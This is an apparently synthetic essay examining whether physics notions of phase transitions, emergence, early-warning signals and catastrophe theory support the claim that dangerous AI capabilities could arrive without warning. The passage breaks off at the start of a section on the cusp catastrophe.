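# Phase Transitions and Emergence in AI Safety Arguments

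## The borrowed terms and the argument built on them

In physics, a phase transition is a change of matter from one large-scale state to another at a particular value of some condition, such as temperature. Ice melts at 0 °C, and iron loses its magnetism at about 770 °C. Emergence, a broader term, is the appearance of large-scale properties with their own variables and laws, so that one can describe them without tracking the parts. Since 2022, machine-learning researchers have applied both terms to large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. On some tasks, small models score no better than chance while larger ones do well. Writers on AI risk have adopted the terms and concluded from them that dangerous abilities could also appear with little or no notice.

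### The no-warning argument

The inference turns up in many versions. Set out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. The capabilities of AI systems undergo phase transitions as developers make the systems larger or train them for longer.
2. At a phase transition, a small change in conditions brings a large change in behaviour, often a change in kind.
3. Measurements made before the transition do not reveal that it is coming, or where it lies.
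4. Some of the capabilities that arrive in this way will be dangerous.
5. Therefore dangerous capabilities may arrive suddenly and unpredictably, and tests of smaller or earlier systems give little assurance about larger or later ones.

According to the no-warning argument, AI capabilities undergo phase transitions and therefore increase steeply and without warning. The evidence is usually a graph on which test scores stay flat and then rise sharply. The argument works only if the graph shows what physicists mean by a phase transition and such transitions really do happen without warning.

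A recent example is *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal computations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that phase transitions are a safety concern because they "undermine our ability to forecast" which abilities a model will end up with. They reason that a slightly larger model or a slightly longer training run might bring a new capability, so testing copies saved partway through training tells developers only so much about the finished model. For the same reason, trends fitted to small models are a poor guide to large ones.

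Just before this, though, Barez and colleagues explain that they use the term "broadly to describe qualitative shifts in behaviour, representations, etc.", without assuming that the shifts are discontinuous. This loose sense of "phase transition" doesn't support the conclusion about forecasting. A model could go from useless to expert at some task along a slow, steady curve that is easy to extrapolate. A steep rise would defeat the forecast, but whether a given capability rises steeply has to be measured. Barez and colleagues do cite such measurements. They also report that a sharp change in overall performance can come from many components that each change gradually, in which case someone monitoring the components might get some warning. They state their definition openly, so their usage is hardly a blunder, but a reader who skips the definition will assume the term has its meaning from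 physics, which is more specific.

### The terms at work in a magnet

The standard teaching example is the Ising model, which Ernst Ising studied in the 1920s with his adviser Wilhelm Lenz. It represents a magnet as a grid of sites, each carrying a spin s that points up (+1) or down (−1). Two neighbouring spins contribute −J to the energy if they point the same way and +J if they don't, and an outside magnetic field h favours one direction over the other. The total energy is

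E = −J Σ s_i s_j − h Σ s_i

where the first sum runs over neighbouring pairs and the second over all the spins.

The control parameters are the conditions an experimenter can vary, here temperature and field. The order parameter is the quantity that distinguishes the phases. For the magnet it is the magnetization m, the average of all the spins, which is zero when ups and downs cancel and ±1 when every spin points the same way. Physicists find the state the magnet settles into using the free energy, F = E − TS, where E is the energy, S is the entropy (a measure of disorder), and the temperature T sets how much the entropy counts. A system in equilibrium has the lowest free energy available to it (Kadanoff 2010, *Theories of Matter*), so the spins tend to align at low temperatures and become disordered at high ones.

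Nobody has solved the three-dimensional model exactly, and the usual first recourse, according to the Edinburgh lecture notes *Mean-Field Theory of the Ising Model*, is an approximation. One replaces each spin's neighbours by the average spin. If a spin has z neighbours (six in a cubic grid), they then act on it like a magnetic field of strength zJm. A single spin in a field B has an average value of tanh(B/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1. Since every spin is like every other, this average has to equal the m one started from. With no outside field,

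m = tanh(zJm / kT).

Zero always solves this equation. To see whether anything else does, plot both sides against m. The left side is a straight line of slope 1. The right side starts out with slope zJ/kT and then flattens. If its starting slope is below 1, the curve never meets the line again and the magnetization is zero. If the starting slope is above 1, the curve rises over the line and crosses it further out, at some positive m, with a mirror image at −m. The changeover comes where the slope is exactly 1, which gives the transition temperature:

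kT_c = zJ.

The free energy tells the same story. Per spin it is zJm²/2 − kT ln[2 cosh(zJm/kT)]. Above T_c a graph of this against m has a single valley at m = 0, and below T_c that valley floor turns into a hump with a valley on either side. Solving the equation for m at a few temperatures gives these values:

| Temperature, as a fraction of T_c | Magnetization m |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.958 |
| 0.9 | 0.525 |
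| 0.99 | 0.172 |
| 0.999 | 0.055 |
| 1 and above | 0 |

The order parameter grows from zero with no jump anywhere in the table, so this is a continuous (or second-order) transition, and physicists call its transition point a critical point. The growth is still very fast near T_c, where m is close to √(3(1 − T/T_c)), a curve that rises vertically from zero. The magnet reaches 17 per cent of full magnetization at one per cent below T_c, and more than half at ten per cent below. Someone who took readings only every five per cent would record zero at T_c and 0.38 at the next step down, and might well report a jump.

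The magnetization of the same magnet can jump if the field changes instead of the temperature. At a constant temperature of 0.9 T_c, m is about +0.525 in a weak upward field. When the field weakens through zero and points slightly down, the equilibrium value becomes about −0.525. This jump is a first-order transition. The magnet can stay in its old state for a while after the field reverses, and this metastability matters for warning signs. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) shows both first-order and continuous transitions on one diagram. A line of first-order transitions runs along zero field and ends at the critical point, with the jump shrinking to zero as the temperature rises to that point. "Phase transition" covers both kinds, so the term alone doesn't imply a jump.

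The formula for T_c is only as accurate as the approximation behind it. On a flat square grid, where each spin has four neighbours, it gives kT_c as 4J, while the exact answer is about 2.27J. For a single row of spins it gives 2J, but Ising found that a row has no transition. Even though researchers wrote this model's rules and know all of them, a reasonable first theory can still overestimate the transition temperature by about three quarters or predict a transition that doesn't exist.

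### Why a strict transition needs an infinite system

Physicists define a phase transition, strictly, as a point where the free energy is not a smooth function of the control parameters. No finite magnet has such a point. Kadanoff gives the reasoning for the Ising model in a few steps. The free energy comes from the partition function Z, a sum with one term, e^(−E/kT), for every possible arrangement of the spins, and F = −kT ln Z. With N spins there are 2^N arrangements. Each term is positive and varies smoothly with temperature and field, so any finite number of them adds up to something positive and smooth, and the logarithm of a smooth positive quantity is smooth as well. Only an infinite sum can produce a kink or a jump. (The equation for m above does have a sharp corner at T_c, because averaging over neighbours is exact only if each spin has infinitely many of them.)

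The point was not obvious to physicists. At a 1937 meeting in memory of Johannes van der Waals, the audience disagreed about whether the partition function could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

In a finite system the transition is rounded, and the rounding shrinks as the system grows. As a rough calculation, suppose that N spins flip only as a block, as spins far below T_c nearly do. Their average in a field h is tanh(Nh/kT). For a single spin, 96 per cent alignment takes a field of 2kT. For a hundred spins it takes a hundredth of that, and for a speck of metal with 10²⁰ atoms about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ kT, which is far too little to notice. Kadanoff says that in everyday samples the blur between phases is mostly too fine to see.

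This leaves a puzzle that philosophers of physics still discuss. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) lists the propositions behind it: real systems display phase transitions, phase transitions occur where the partition function has a singularity, and statistical mechanics describes them. These cannot all be true if real systems are finite. Kadanoff concludes that phases, strictly speaking, are a product of extrapolating the behaviour of large bodies to an infinite limit.

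On these grounds, no neural network has ever had a phase transition, because every network is finite, but the same reasoning rules out boiling water. A more useful question is whether the change gets steeper as the system grows, as it should if it is the finite-system version of a real transition. This is easy to check in the magnet, because the temperature and the number of spins can be varied independently. It is harder in language models. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review of the concept from physics to computer science, notes that the "size" of such a model could mean its run time, its training data or its number of parameters. Very often, researchers also use size as the control parameter, plotted along the horizontal axis. They can't test whether the change sharpens until they choose one quantity to serve as size and a different one to serve as the control parameter.

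### What Anderson meant by "more is different"

Discussions of emergence in physics usually cite Anderson's 1972 essay *More Is Different*. The essay doesn't use the word "emergence", as McKenzie points out; Anderson first used the term in print in 1981. He was arguing against the idea that only people looking for the basic laws of matter are doing fundamental science. He accepted that everything obeys those laws, but denied that anyone could start from them and rebuild the world. Chemistry obeys the laws of many-body physics, and cell biology obeys those of molecular biology, but at each stage, he wrote, "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations are necessary".

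His opening example is a series of increasingly heavy molecules. Ammonia is a small pyramid with a nitrogen atom at its tip, and quantum mechanics lets the nitrogen pass through the base to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out about thirty billion times a second. Averaged over time, the molecule points neither way, as the symmetry of the underlying laws requires. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had seen it flip at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about forty atoms, made by a living thing, keeps its handedness permanently, so a chemist describes it by its handedness and ignores flipping. The appropriate description changes gradually as the molecules get heavier, without a jump at any point in the series.

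Anderson does write in the essay that a crystal "suddenly and unpredictably" displays a new symmetry, and that very large systems undergo "mathematically sharp, singular" phase transitions. But he also says that people in the mid-nineteenth century could work out the regularity of crystals without complicated reasoning. His example of real difficulty is superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold metals. The effect had already been seen in the laboratory, but physicists took thirty years to explain it after they had every law they needed.

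Anderson's argument is about the step from the laws of the parts to the behaviour of the whole, and it does not imply that the behaviour appears suddenly or is surprising. Applied to AI, it supports the modest and probably true claim that knowing a network's design and training rule does not tell you what the network will be able to do. It leaves open whether one can measure the behaviour of whole networks and extend the trend. The line that best supports the no-warning argument is his rejection of "simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles" to large aggregates. But he was comparing a handful of particles with a visible lump of matter, and the difference between one very large model and another ten times its size may not be comparable.

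Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence, but the distinction matters less for forecasting than it may seem to. On David Chalmers's definitions, which McKenzie quotes, a large-scale phenomenon is weakly emergent if truths about it are unexpected given the principles that govern the parts, and strongly emergent if nobody could deduce those truths from the parts even in principle. The magnet is weakly emergent at most, since its magnetization can be calculated from the spins. McKenzie's impression is that most physicists accept only weak emergence, though he names two, Ellis and Drossel, who argue that condensed matter supports the strong form. Forecasters can fail to anticipate a weakly emergent property, yet they could predict a strongly emergent one if it followed a regular curve from one large system to the next, even without knowing what produces the curve.

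### Four properties that come apart

A change can be sudden, qualitatively new, unpredictable in principle, or merely unpredicted. The loose use of "emergence" and "phase transition" tends to conflate these properties, so that evidence for one is taken as evidence for the others. McKenzie defines emergence by novelty alone, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack, and holds that nobody has shown discontinuity or unpredictability to be necessary or sufficient for it.

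Physics has examples of most combinations. Boiling is sudden, with a large drop in density at a fixed temperature, but by McKenzie's standard steam is not qualitatively new, because water can also go from liquid to gas by a path of high pressure and temperature without any abrupt change. Glasses, by contrast, have new properties but form through a smooth crossover as the material cools. Superconductivity was new and unexpected, but physicists later explained it with laws they already had, so it could in principle have been predicted. Theorists predicted some other new states before anyone made them, including the Bose–Einstein condensate in dilute gases, in which atoms collect in a single quantum state. Good examples of changes that are unpredictable in principle are much harder to find. Chaotic systems are the usual candidate, but they are hard to predict because small errors in the starting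 measurements grow, which can happen without a phase transition.

The record does give the no-warning argument some support, for a reason that isn't among its premises. McKenzie notes that most new states of matter were found by experiment rather than theory, even though theorists knew the microscopic laws. He therefore finds it unsurprising that the abilities of language models have caught their designers off guard, since materials are far better understood than these models and still hard to predict. That seems right, and it is a reason to expect surprises whether or not anything resembles a phase transition. But the difficulty he describes is in predicting which states exist. Once physicists have found a state, they can usually map where it begins, as with the melting points listed in handbooks.

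### Five questions for any claimed transition

Someone who says an AI capability arrives by a phase transition should be able to answer the following questions or explain why they don't matter.

1. What is the control parameter? It might be training steps, training examples, parameters or total computation. A change that looks abrupt over the course of one training run need not look abrupt across a family of models of different sizes, so evidence about one of these does not transfer automatically to another.

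2. What is the order parameter? In the magnet it is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other, and there is a theory of how it behaves in between. A score on a test may be nothing of the kind. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the score can leap while the skill underneath improves steadily, which is the centre of the dispute over emergent abilities.

3. Does the change sharpen as the system grows? This is what separates the trace of a real transition from a curve that merely happens to be steep, and it requires a measure of size distinct from the control parameter.

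4. Could anyone have found its location beforehand? The fair test uses only what was available before the change. Identifying the signs afterwards, with the finished system on the bench, is a good deal easier.

5. Does the safety conclusion depend on the answers? It may not. Water freezes by a first-order transition, as abrupt a change as physics offers, and people lag their pipes in autumn because they know the temperature at which it happens. On the other side, suppose a laboratory tests for a dangerous skill only once every time it multiplies its training computation by ten. A perfectly smooth rise could then go from harmless to dangerous between two tests, and the laboratory would have had no warning, with no phase transition involved.

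## When physics can say in advance where a transition will occur

According to the no-warning argument, measurements made before a phase transition do not show where it lies. Yet physicists often locate transitions, some to more than ten decimal places. A capability that arrived by a phase transition might therefore be unusually easy to forecast, but this depends on the system. Knowing where a transition lies is also different from knowing when a particular system will go through it.

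### Transition points that physicists have calculated

The best case for the reply is the Ising magnet on a flat square grid. Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier located its transition in 1941. Write K for J/kT, so that K is small when the magnet is hot. For a hot magnet, one can write the partition function as a sum over closed loops drawn on the grid, in which each unit of length contributes a factor tanh K. For a cold magnet, the loops are the borders between regions of up and down spins, and each unit of length contributes e^(−2K). The two sums have the same form, so every hot magnet has a cold partner, and a kink in the free energy at one temperature implies a kink at the partner's temperature. If there is only one kink, it has to be its own partner:

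e^(−2K) = tanh K.

The solution is e^(−2K) = √2 − 1, which gives

kT_c/J = 2/ln(1 + √2) ≈ 2.269.

Kramers and Wannier had to assume there was only one transition. In 1944, Lars Onsager calculated the whole partition function without that assumption and got the same temperature.

Nobody has managed this for the three-dimensional magnet, so its transition temperature comes from simulation. Ferrenberg, Xu and Landau (2018), in *Pushing the Limits of Monte Carlo Simulations for the 3d Ising Model*, simulated cubes from 16 to 1,024 spins along each edge and used about twenty million hours of processor time. Their result is K_c = 0.221654626, with an uncertainty of 5 in the last digit, so kT_c/J is about 4.5115. The simulated values listed in *Monte Carlo critical isotherms for Ising lattices* extend the comparison to a four-dimensional grid. The mean-field estimate, which replaces each spin's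 neighbours by the average spin, improves as the neighbours become more numerous:

| Grid | Neighbours per spin | Mean-field kT_c/J | Actual kT_c/J | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | 4 | 2.269 (exact) | 76% |
| Cubic | 6 | 6 | 4.512 (simulation) | 33% |
| Four-dimensional | 8 | 8 | 6.680 (simulation) | 20% |

Percolation is an even simpler model. Each site on a large square grid is filled at random with probability p. At low p the filled sites form small islands, and above a threshold p_c one connected cluster stretches across the grid, however large the grid is. If the links between sites are filled instead, the threshold is exactly 1/2. No exact value is known for sites, but researchers have estimated it in dozens of studies since 1960, according to *Results for a critical threshold, the correction-to-scaling exponent and susceptibility amplitude ratio* (Ziff, 2011).

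Four sites are enough for a decent estimate of the threshold. A two-by-two block has a filled path from top to bottom if either column is full, which happens with probability 2p² − p⁴. We can then treat each block as a single site of a coarser grid, and count it as filled if a path crosses it. At the threshold the pattern should look much the same at either scale, so the estimate is the p between 0 and 1 at which 2p² − p⁴ = p. This is 0.618, and the true threshold is about 0.593. Working up from small grids by computer gives much more precise estimates. Mertens (2021), in *Exact Percolation Probability on the Square Lattice*, counted every crossing pattern on squares of up to 24 by 24 sites. He lists published estimates from 0.590 ± 0.010 in 1964 to 0.59274605079210 in 2015, the last calculated from strips only 22 sites wide.

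This counts against the no-warning argument, because small grids that have no sharp transition together locate the transition of an infinite grid to about thirteen decimal places. But the extrapolation depends on theory. Ferrenberg and colleagues, for instance, use a formula for how the apparent transition temperature shifts with the size of the cube, and they fit correction terms for the smaller cubes. All of these are also models whose rules a physicist wrote down, whereas the temperature at which iron loses its magnetism, 770 °C, is a measured value.

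### Slowing down near a critical point

A continuous transition can also be located without any knowledge of the interactions, by watching how the system recovers from small disturbances. Near such a transition, the free energy of the magnet is approximately

F = am²/2 + bm⁴/4,

where b is positive and a is proportional to T − T_c. Above T_c this is a valley with its floor at m = 0, and a is the curvature of the floor. As the magnet cools towards T_c, a shrinks and the floor flattens.

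Suppose that the magnetization slides downhill at a rate equal to the slope, with time in suitable units. For small m the slope is am, so dm/dt = −am, and a disturbance dies away as e^(−at). The recovery time is therefore 1/a, which grows without limit as a approaches zero. This is critical slowing down. Random jostling has a larger effect too. If noise of strength σ adds σ² to the variance per unit of time, and the pull of the valley removes 2a times the variance, the two balance when

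variance = σ²/2a.

Halving the distance to T_c doubles both the recovery time and the variance. It also makes each reading more like the one before it, since the correlation between readings a time t apart, called the autocorrelation, is e^(−at). Autocorrelation is often the easiest of the three to measure.

To see how this becomes a forecast, take some invented figures for a magnet like iron. An experimenter who doesn't know T_c finds that the magnet recovers in 10 seconds at 790 °C and in 20 seconds at 780 °C. The recovery rates are 0.10 and 0.05 per second, and a straight line through them reaches zero at 770 °C. The experimenter has located the transition from one side, with no theory of iron and without ever crossing it. (In a real magnet the line bends near T_c, because the mean-field approximation fails there, so the estimate would be somewhat off.)

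### Why a first-order transition can give no notice

In *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions*, Hagstrom and Levin (2021) point out a paradox in using signs such as slowing down as alarms. The changes people most want to foresee, such as the collapse of a fishery or a government, are abrupt and hard to reverse, like first-order transitions, which have no precursors in the equilibrium theory. Slowing down is a feature of continuous transitions, which involve no jump and reverse when the conditions do.

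A slightly longer formula for the free energy shows why:

F = am²/2 − bm⁴/4 + cm⁶/6,

with b and c positive, and a falling as the system cools. The minus sign allows a second valley to form away from m = 0. Its floor is where the slope is zero, so a − bm² + cm⁴ = 0. The two phases balance when both floors are at the same height, so a/2 − bm²/4 + cm⁴/6 = 0 as well. Together these give m² = 3b/(4c) and

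a = 3b²/(16c).

At this value of a, the equilibrium state jumps from m = 0 to m = √(3b/(4c)). But the curvature at m = 0 is still a, which is comfortably above zero. The old valley is intact, and a system sitting in it can remain there, metastable, until a falls to zero and the valley disappears. Physicists call that limit the spinodal point. With b = c = 1 the numbers are as follows:

| a | Recovery time in the old phase | Barrier out of the old phase, relative to its height at balance |
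|---|---|---|
| 0.1875 (phases balance) | 5.3 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 10 | 26% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.2% |
| 0 (spinodal point) | infinite | 0 |

Nothing special happens to the recovery time at the point where the phases balance. An experimenter who extrapolated the recovery rate to zero, as with the iron, would correctly forecast the spinodal point, a = 0, but the system could change phase at any time after the point of balance. How soon it changes depends on the barrier and the noise. Hagstrom and Levin give diamond as the extreme case. Graphite has the lower free energy at ordinary temperature and pressure, but the barrier is so high that diamonds last practically forever.

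### Supercooled water

Water's freezing point is well known, but the moment when a sample freezes is unpredictable. Clean water in a smooth container can stay liquid well below 0 °C, and tiny drops of very pure water can do so almost to −40 °C. Ice has lower free energy than liquid water throughout that range, but the first crystal has to start small, and small crystals are unstable.

In the standard textbook account, a spherical crystal of radius r lowers the free energy in proportion to its volume and raises it in proportion to its surface:

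ΔG = −(4/3)πr³g + 4πr²γ,

where g is the free energy gained per unit volume of ice and γ is the cost per unit area of the boundary between ice and water. Below a critical radius of 2γ/g, a crystal lowers its free energy by melting, and above it by growing. To freeze, the water needs a chance fluctuation that carries a crystal over a barrier of height 16πγ³/(3g²). The expected number of such events per unit of volume and time, the nucleation rate, is roughly

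R = A e^(−barrier/kT),

where A depends on how often molecules attach to the crystal.

Since g is proportional to the number of degrees below freezing, the barrier shrinks as the inverse square of that number. Cooling the water twice as far below freezing cuts the barrier to a quarter, for example from 80kT to about 20kT, which raises the rate by a factor of roughly 10²⁶. At 0 °C, g is zero, so the barrier is infinite and pure water never freezes. There is therefore a range of temperatures where freezing is possible but would take longer than anyone could wait, and a few degrees further down it is almost immediate.

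In between, the moment of freezing is random even if one knows the rate exactly. Suppose a tube of water produces on average one successful crystal an hour. The chance that it is still liquid after t hours is e^(−t), so half of all such tubes freeze within 42 minutes and one in twenty lasts beyond three hours. A tube that has lasted three hours is no more likely to freeze in the next hour than a fresh one. Someone could forecast how many of a thousand tubes will have frozen by noon, to within a few dozen, but could give only odds for a single tube. In practice, dust and scratches give crystals a surface to start on and lower the barrier by an amount that varies from tube to tube, so even estimating the odds takes some work.

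### When slowing down comes before the jump

A metastable system gives warning if it survives long enough to get near the spinodal point. In the mean-field magnet at 0.9 T_c, the upward state survives a reversed field of up to about 0.022 zJ. As the field approaches that limit, the state's free-energy valley grows shallow and moves towards the hump beside it, until the two merge and vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation. Hagstrom and Levin propose this bifurcation as the right physical model for abrupt collapses because it combines the jump of a first-order transition with the slowing down of a continuous one.

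The amount of warning depends on the noise. Near a saddle-node, the system behaves like dx/dt = r − x², where r is the remaining distance to the limit. It rests at x = √r, and a small disturbance there decays at a rate of 2√r, so the recovery time grows only as 1/√r. (Hagstrom and Levin state that it grows as 1/r near the magnet's spinodal point, but that doesn't follow from the equation of motion they use, and it overstates the warning.) The barrier shrinks as r^(3/2). When the system has covered three quarters of the distance, the recovery time has only doubled, but the barrier has fallen to an eighth of its original height. If noise can carry the system over a barrier that low, the system jumps before the slowing down is noticeable. The conditions must also change slowly compared with the recovery time, or the system reaches the limit before anyone has enough readings to see a trend.

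In ordinary materials, heat can push the system out of its metastable state before it reaches a spinodal point, which is the usual explanation for why physicists have rarely seen critical behaviour near one. Such behaviour should be easier to see in systems where heat hardly matters. Hagstrom and Levin use the example of a bundle of fibres that share a load equally. Each fibre breaks at its own random limit, and the surviving fibres take on its share of the load, which may set off an avalanche of further breaks. As the load rises, the average size of these avalanches grows as one over the square root of the distance to failure, until one avalanche destroys the bundle.

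Hagstrom and Levin tried to forecast when one simulated bundle would fail, which it did at time 0.25009. They fitted the avalanche sizes with a curve that goes to infinity at some future time and compared it with a parabola, which never does. With data up to time 0.1, the parabola fitted better. From 0.15 onwards, the first curve fitted far better, and the predicted failure time approached the true one. This was a real forecast with a stated uncertainty, but it came from a single run, and they knew which curve to fit because they knew the model. They could also have predicted the failure without the avalanches. If the breaking limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then at a stretch of x a fraction 1 − x of the fibres survives, and together they carry a load of x(1 − x) per original fibre, which can never exceed 1/4.

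### False alarms and missed collapses

Ecologists and climate scientists adopted critical slowing down as a general warning sign after Marten Scheffer and colleagues published a review in *Nature* in 2009. The review, *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, proposed watching for slower recovery, rising variance and rising autocorrelation in systems as different as lakes, the climate and the brain before a seizure. It cited an analysis that found rising autocorrelation before each of eight abrupt climate shifts in the distant past. It also acknowledged that false alarms can occur and that a rare shock can cause a shift with no signal beforehand.

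Some of the better evidence came two years later, in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). Researchers added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilize its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the food web had finished changing. The change was already under way by then, so this may be less notice than it sounds, but it was a correct prediction about a whole ecosystem.

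Evidence from historical records is weaker, as Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed by simulation in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*. They modelled a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size, and kept conditions constant so that nothing pushed it towards a tipping point. The population still collapsed by chance in 266 runs. They then examined the period before each collapse, as researchers do with historical records. Many of these runs showed markedly stronger upward trends in variance and autocorrelation than runs of the model in general.

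A population can cross the threshold by chance only through a quick string of losses. Such a string looks like autocorrelation, even though the pull back to the normal size is as strong as ever and recovery has not slowed. A record made up only of collapses will therefore tend to contain apparent warnings. A forecaster needs to know how often a collapse follows a signal, which is different from how often a signal precedes a known collapse.

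Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen had already raised the possibility of chance transitions in the climate record in *Tipping points: Early warning and wishful thinking* (2010). If a given shift did happen by chance, a better statistic would not have helped predict it. Boettiger and Hastings concede in a comment, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), that purely random transitions may never be detectable in advance.

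Warning signs are often unreliable even when a system is approaching a tipping point. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings used data from a simulated population, from water fleas in a laboratory tank that experimenters were pushing towards a crash, and from an Antarctic ice core covering the lead-up to a glaciation. They fitted two models to each dataset, one of a stable system and one of a system nearing a saddle-node bifurcation. They then generated 500 artificial records from each fitted model and tested how well they could tell the two groups of records apart, either by looking for rising variance or by comparing how well the two models fitted.

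| Data | Readings | Collapses caught at 5% false alarms: variance | Same: model fitting | False alarms when catching 90% of collapses: variance | Same: model fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, rising variance did about as well as guessing, even though the records were generated to have exactly the kind of tipping point the method assumes, which Boettiger and Hastings call a best-case scenario. Model fitting's perfect score on the ice core shows that the two fitted models are easy to tell apart with 121 readings, but not that either model describes the ancient climate.

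Later tests have given little support to the idea of a general early warning signal. Researchers have reported that the signals have limited use on real lake data, falsely predict abrupt losses of sea ice, and also precede changes that are not catastrophic. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports another failure, in honey bee colonies. Part of the trouble may be that real systems have many variables, and the result depends on which ones researchers measure. As the title of *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) indicates, the number of dimensions can hide a signal or exaggerate it.

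### Phase diagrams that no algorithm can compute

Even perfect knowledge of a system's rules isn't always enough to predict a transition. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf studied quantum spins on a square grid, where each spin interacts only with its neighbours and in the same way everywhere. They proved that no algorithm can determine, for every possible set of interactions, whether there is a gap between the system's lowest energy and the next. This gap has to close at a quantum phase transition.

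Bausch, Cubitt and Watson (2019), in *Uncomputability of Phase Diagrams*, extended the result to the kind of question an experimenter might ask. Their material has one adjustable parameter, φ, comparable to a magnetic field or a pressure. At every value of φ, the material is in one of two phases. A simple measurement, averaged over the grid, gives 0 in one phase and 1 in the other. No algorithm can determine the phase for every value of φ, even with a complete description of the interactions.

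In their proof, Bausch and colleagues choose the interactions so that the lowest-energy arrangement of the spins represents the successive steps of a computation. The computation reads the dial setting as a string of binary digits and passes them to a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Further interactions put the whole grid into one phase if the program eventually halts and into the other if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. An algorithm that computed the phase diagram could decide this, so no such algorithm exists. In the earlier work the undecidable cases could be isolated points on the dial, but here they fill whole intervals.

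This is probably the closest physics comes to the no-warning argument's claim about measurements. If the program halts only after an enormous number of steps, a grid too small to hold the whole run should look exactly as it would if the program never halted. Tests on small samples would then give no indication of how a larger one behaves, and there is no general way to calculate how large a sample is needed.

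But the construction is extremely artificial. Its interactions are designed only to run a program, and it would be odd to find a natural crystal that did the same. The theorem also concerns an infinite grid at zero temperature, and it rules out only a method that works in all cases. The exact result for the square-grid magnet and the simulations of the cubic one still stand. Bausch and colleagues describe their result as a step closer to standard problems in the physics of materials, which is fair, but it gives very little reason to expect surprises from any particular system.

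### What a forecast needs

Lenton (2011), writing about climate tipping points, ranks early warnings by strength. The weakest is knowing that an event could occur, a stronger one is judging that it is becoming more likely, and the strongest is forecasting when it will happen. Physicists can give any of these warnings, depending on what they know about the system.

Predicting where a transition will occur requires either a model of how the parts interact or observations of the same transition happening many times. The model has to be accurate, as the errors of the mean-field estimate show. People learned the freezing point of water from repeated observation, but no such record exists for a system that will go through the change only once, such as the Earth's climate.

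Predicting a transition also requires measuring the control parameter, just as knowing the exact transition temperature is useful only with a thermometer. The experimenters at the lake knew how many predators they had added, but the manager of an ordinary lake may not know which condition is changing, or how fast. Boettiger and Hastings note that the usual warning signs depend on a gradual drift towards the threshold, so they fail when conditions change suddenly.

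Lastly, the system must be close to equilibrium, or someone must know its dynamics. The calculated transition points all describe systems in equilibrium, and supercooled water is not in equilibrium. Physicists can still estimate the probability that it will freeze in a given time if they know the nucleation rate, which describes how it leaves the metastable state. Without that rate, they know only that the water will not freeze above 0 °C. Researchers who look for warning signs in neural network training are well placed to meet one of these conditions, since they can record the number of training steps exactly, but they seldom have a model of the interactions comparable to the one for the Ising magnet.

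## Catastrophe theory in the 1970s

Predicting a transition usually requires either a model of how the parts interact or a record of the same transition happening many times. In the 1970s a group of mathematicians hoped to predict transitions with less information. They had a theorem about the shapes that sudden change can take, and they thought it could apply to riots and stock-market crashes as well as bending girders. René Thom, a French topologist who had won the Fields Medal in 1958, set out the idea in a difficult book in 1972. Christopher Zeeman of the University of Warwick supplied the name "catastrophe theory", many of the applications and much of the publicity. In this theory, a catastrophe is any sudden jump, harmful or not.

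Zeeman wrote in *Catastrophe Theory*, a 1976 article for *Scientific American*, that the theory's most important uses might turn out to be in biology and the social sciences. Jones (1975) recommended it to ecologists in *The Application of Catastrophe Theory to Ecological Systems*, and Zwick (1978) used it in *Dialectics and Catastrophe* to model the Marxist principle that changes of quantity become changes of quality. In *The Crash of Catastrophe Theory*, Szpiro (2006) mentions a painting by Salvador Dalí, linguists who saw catastrophes in sound shifts, and traffic engineers who saw them in jams. He writes that some enthusiasts thought they would soon be able to predict exactly when the next market crash or civil war would happen.

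### What Thom's theorem covers

The theorem is about systems that settle at a local minimum of some quantity, called the potential, such as the energy stored in a spring or the free energy of a magnet. The potential depends on the state of the system and on a few control parameters, which change slowly enough for the state to keep up. As the parameters change, the minima move. Sometimes the minimum the system is in disappears, and the system falls into another one.

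Thom asked what the potential can look like around a point where valleys appear or merge. With no more than four control parameters, there are only seven possibilities, which Zeeman lists with their formulas:

| Catastrophe | Control parameters | State variables | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 1 | 1 | x³/3 − ax |
| Cusp | 2 | 1 | x⁴/4 − ax − bx²/2 |
| Swallowtail | 3 | 1 | x⁵/5 − ax − bx²/2 − cx³/3 |
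| Butterfly | 4 | 1 | x⁶/6 − ax − bx²/2 − cx³/3 − dx⁴/4 |
| Hyperbolic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ + y³ + ax + by + cxy |
| Elliptic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ − xy² + ax + by + cx² + cy² |
| Parabolic umbilic | 4 | 2 | x²y + y⁴ + ax + by + cx² + dy² |

The theorem is sound and surprising, but it applies only to systems that have a smooth, generic potential. Generic means that a slight change to the potential would leave its shape intact. Two shapes count as the same if smoothly stretching or bending the axes turns one into the other, so the theorem gives no distances or units. It is also a local result, which means it describes only the surroundings of one point. In his overview for *Catastrophe Theory* (Johnson and Lacher, 1983), Ian Stewart, a Warwick mathematician who worked on the theory, still counted the step from local to global results among the unsolved problems.

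### The cusp, with numbers

Most applications use the cusp:

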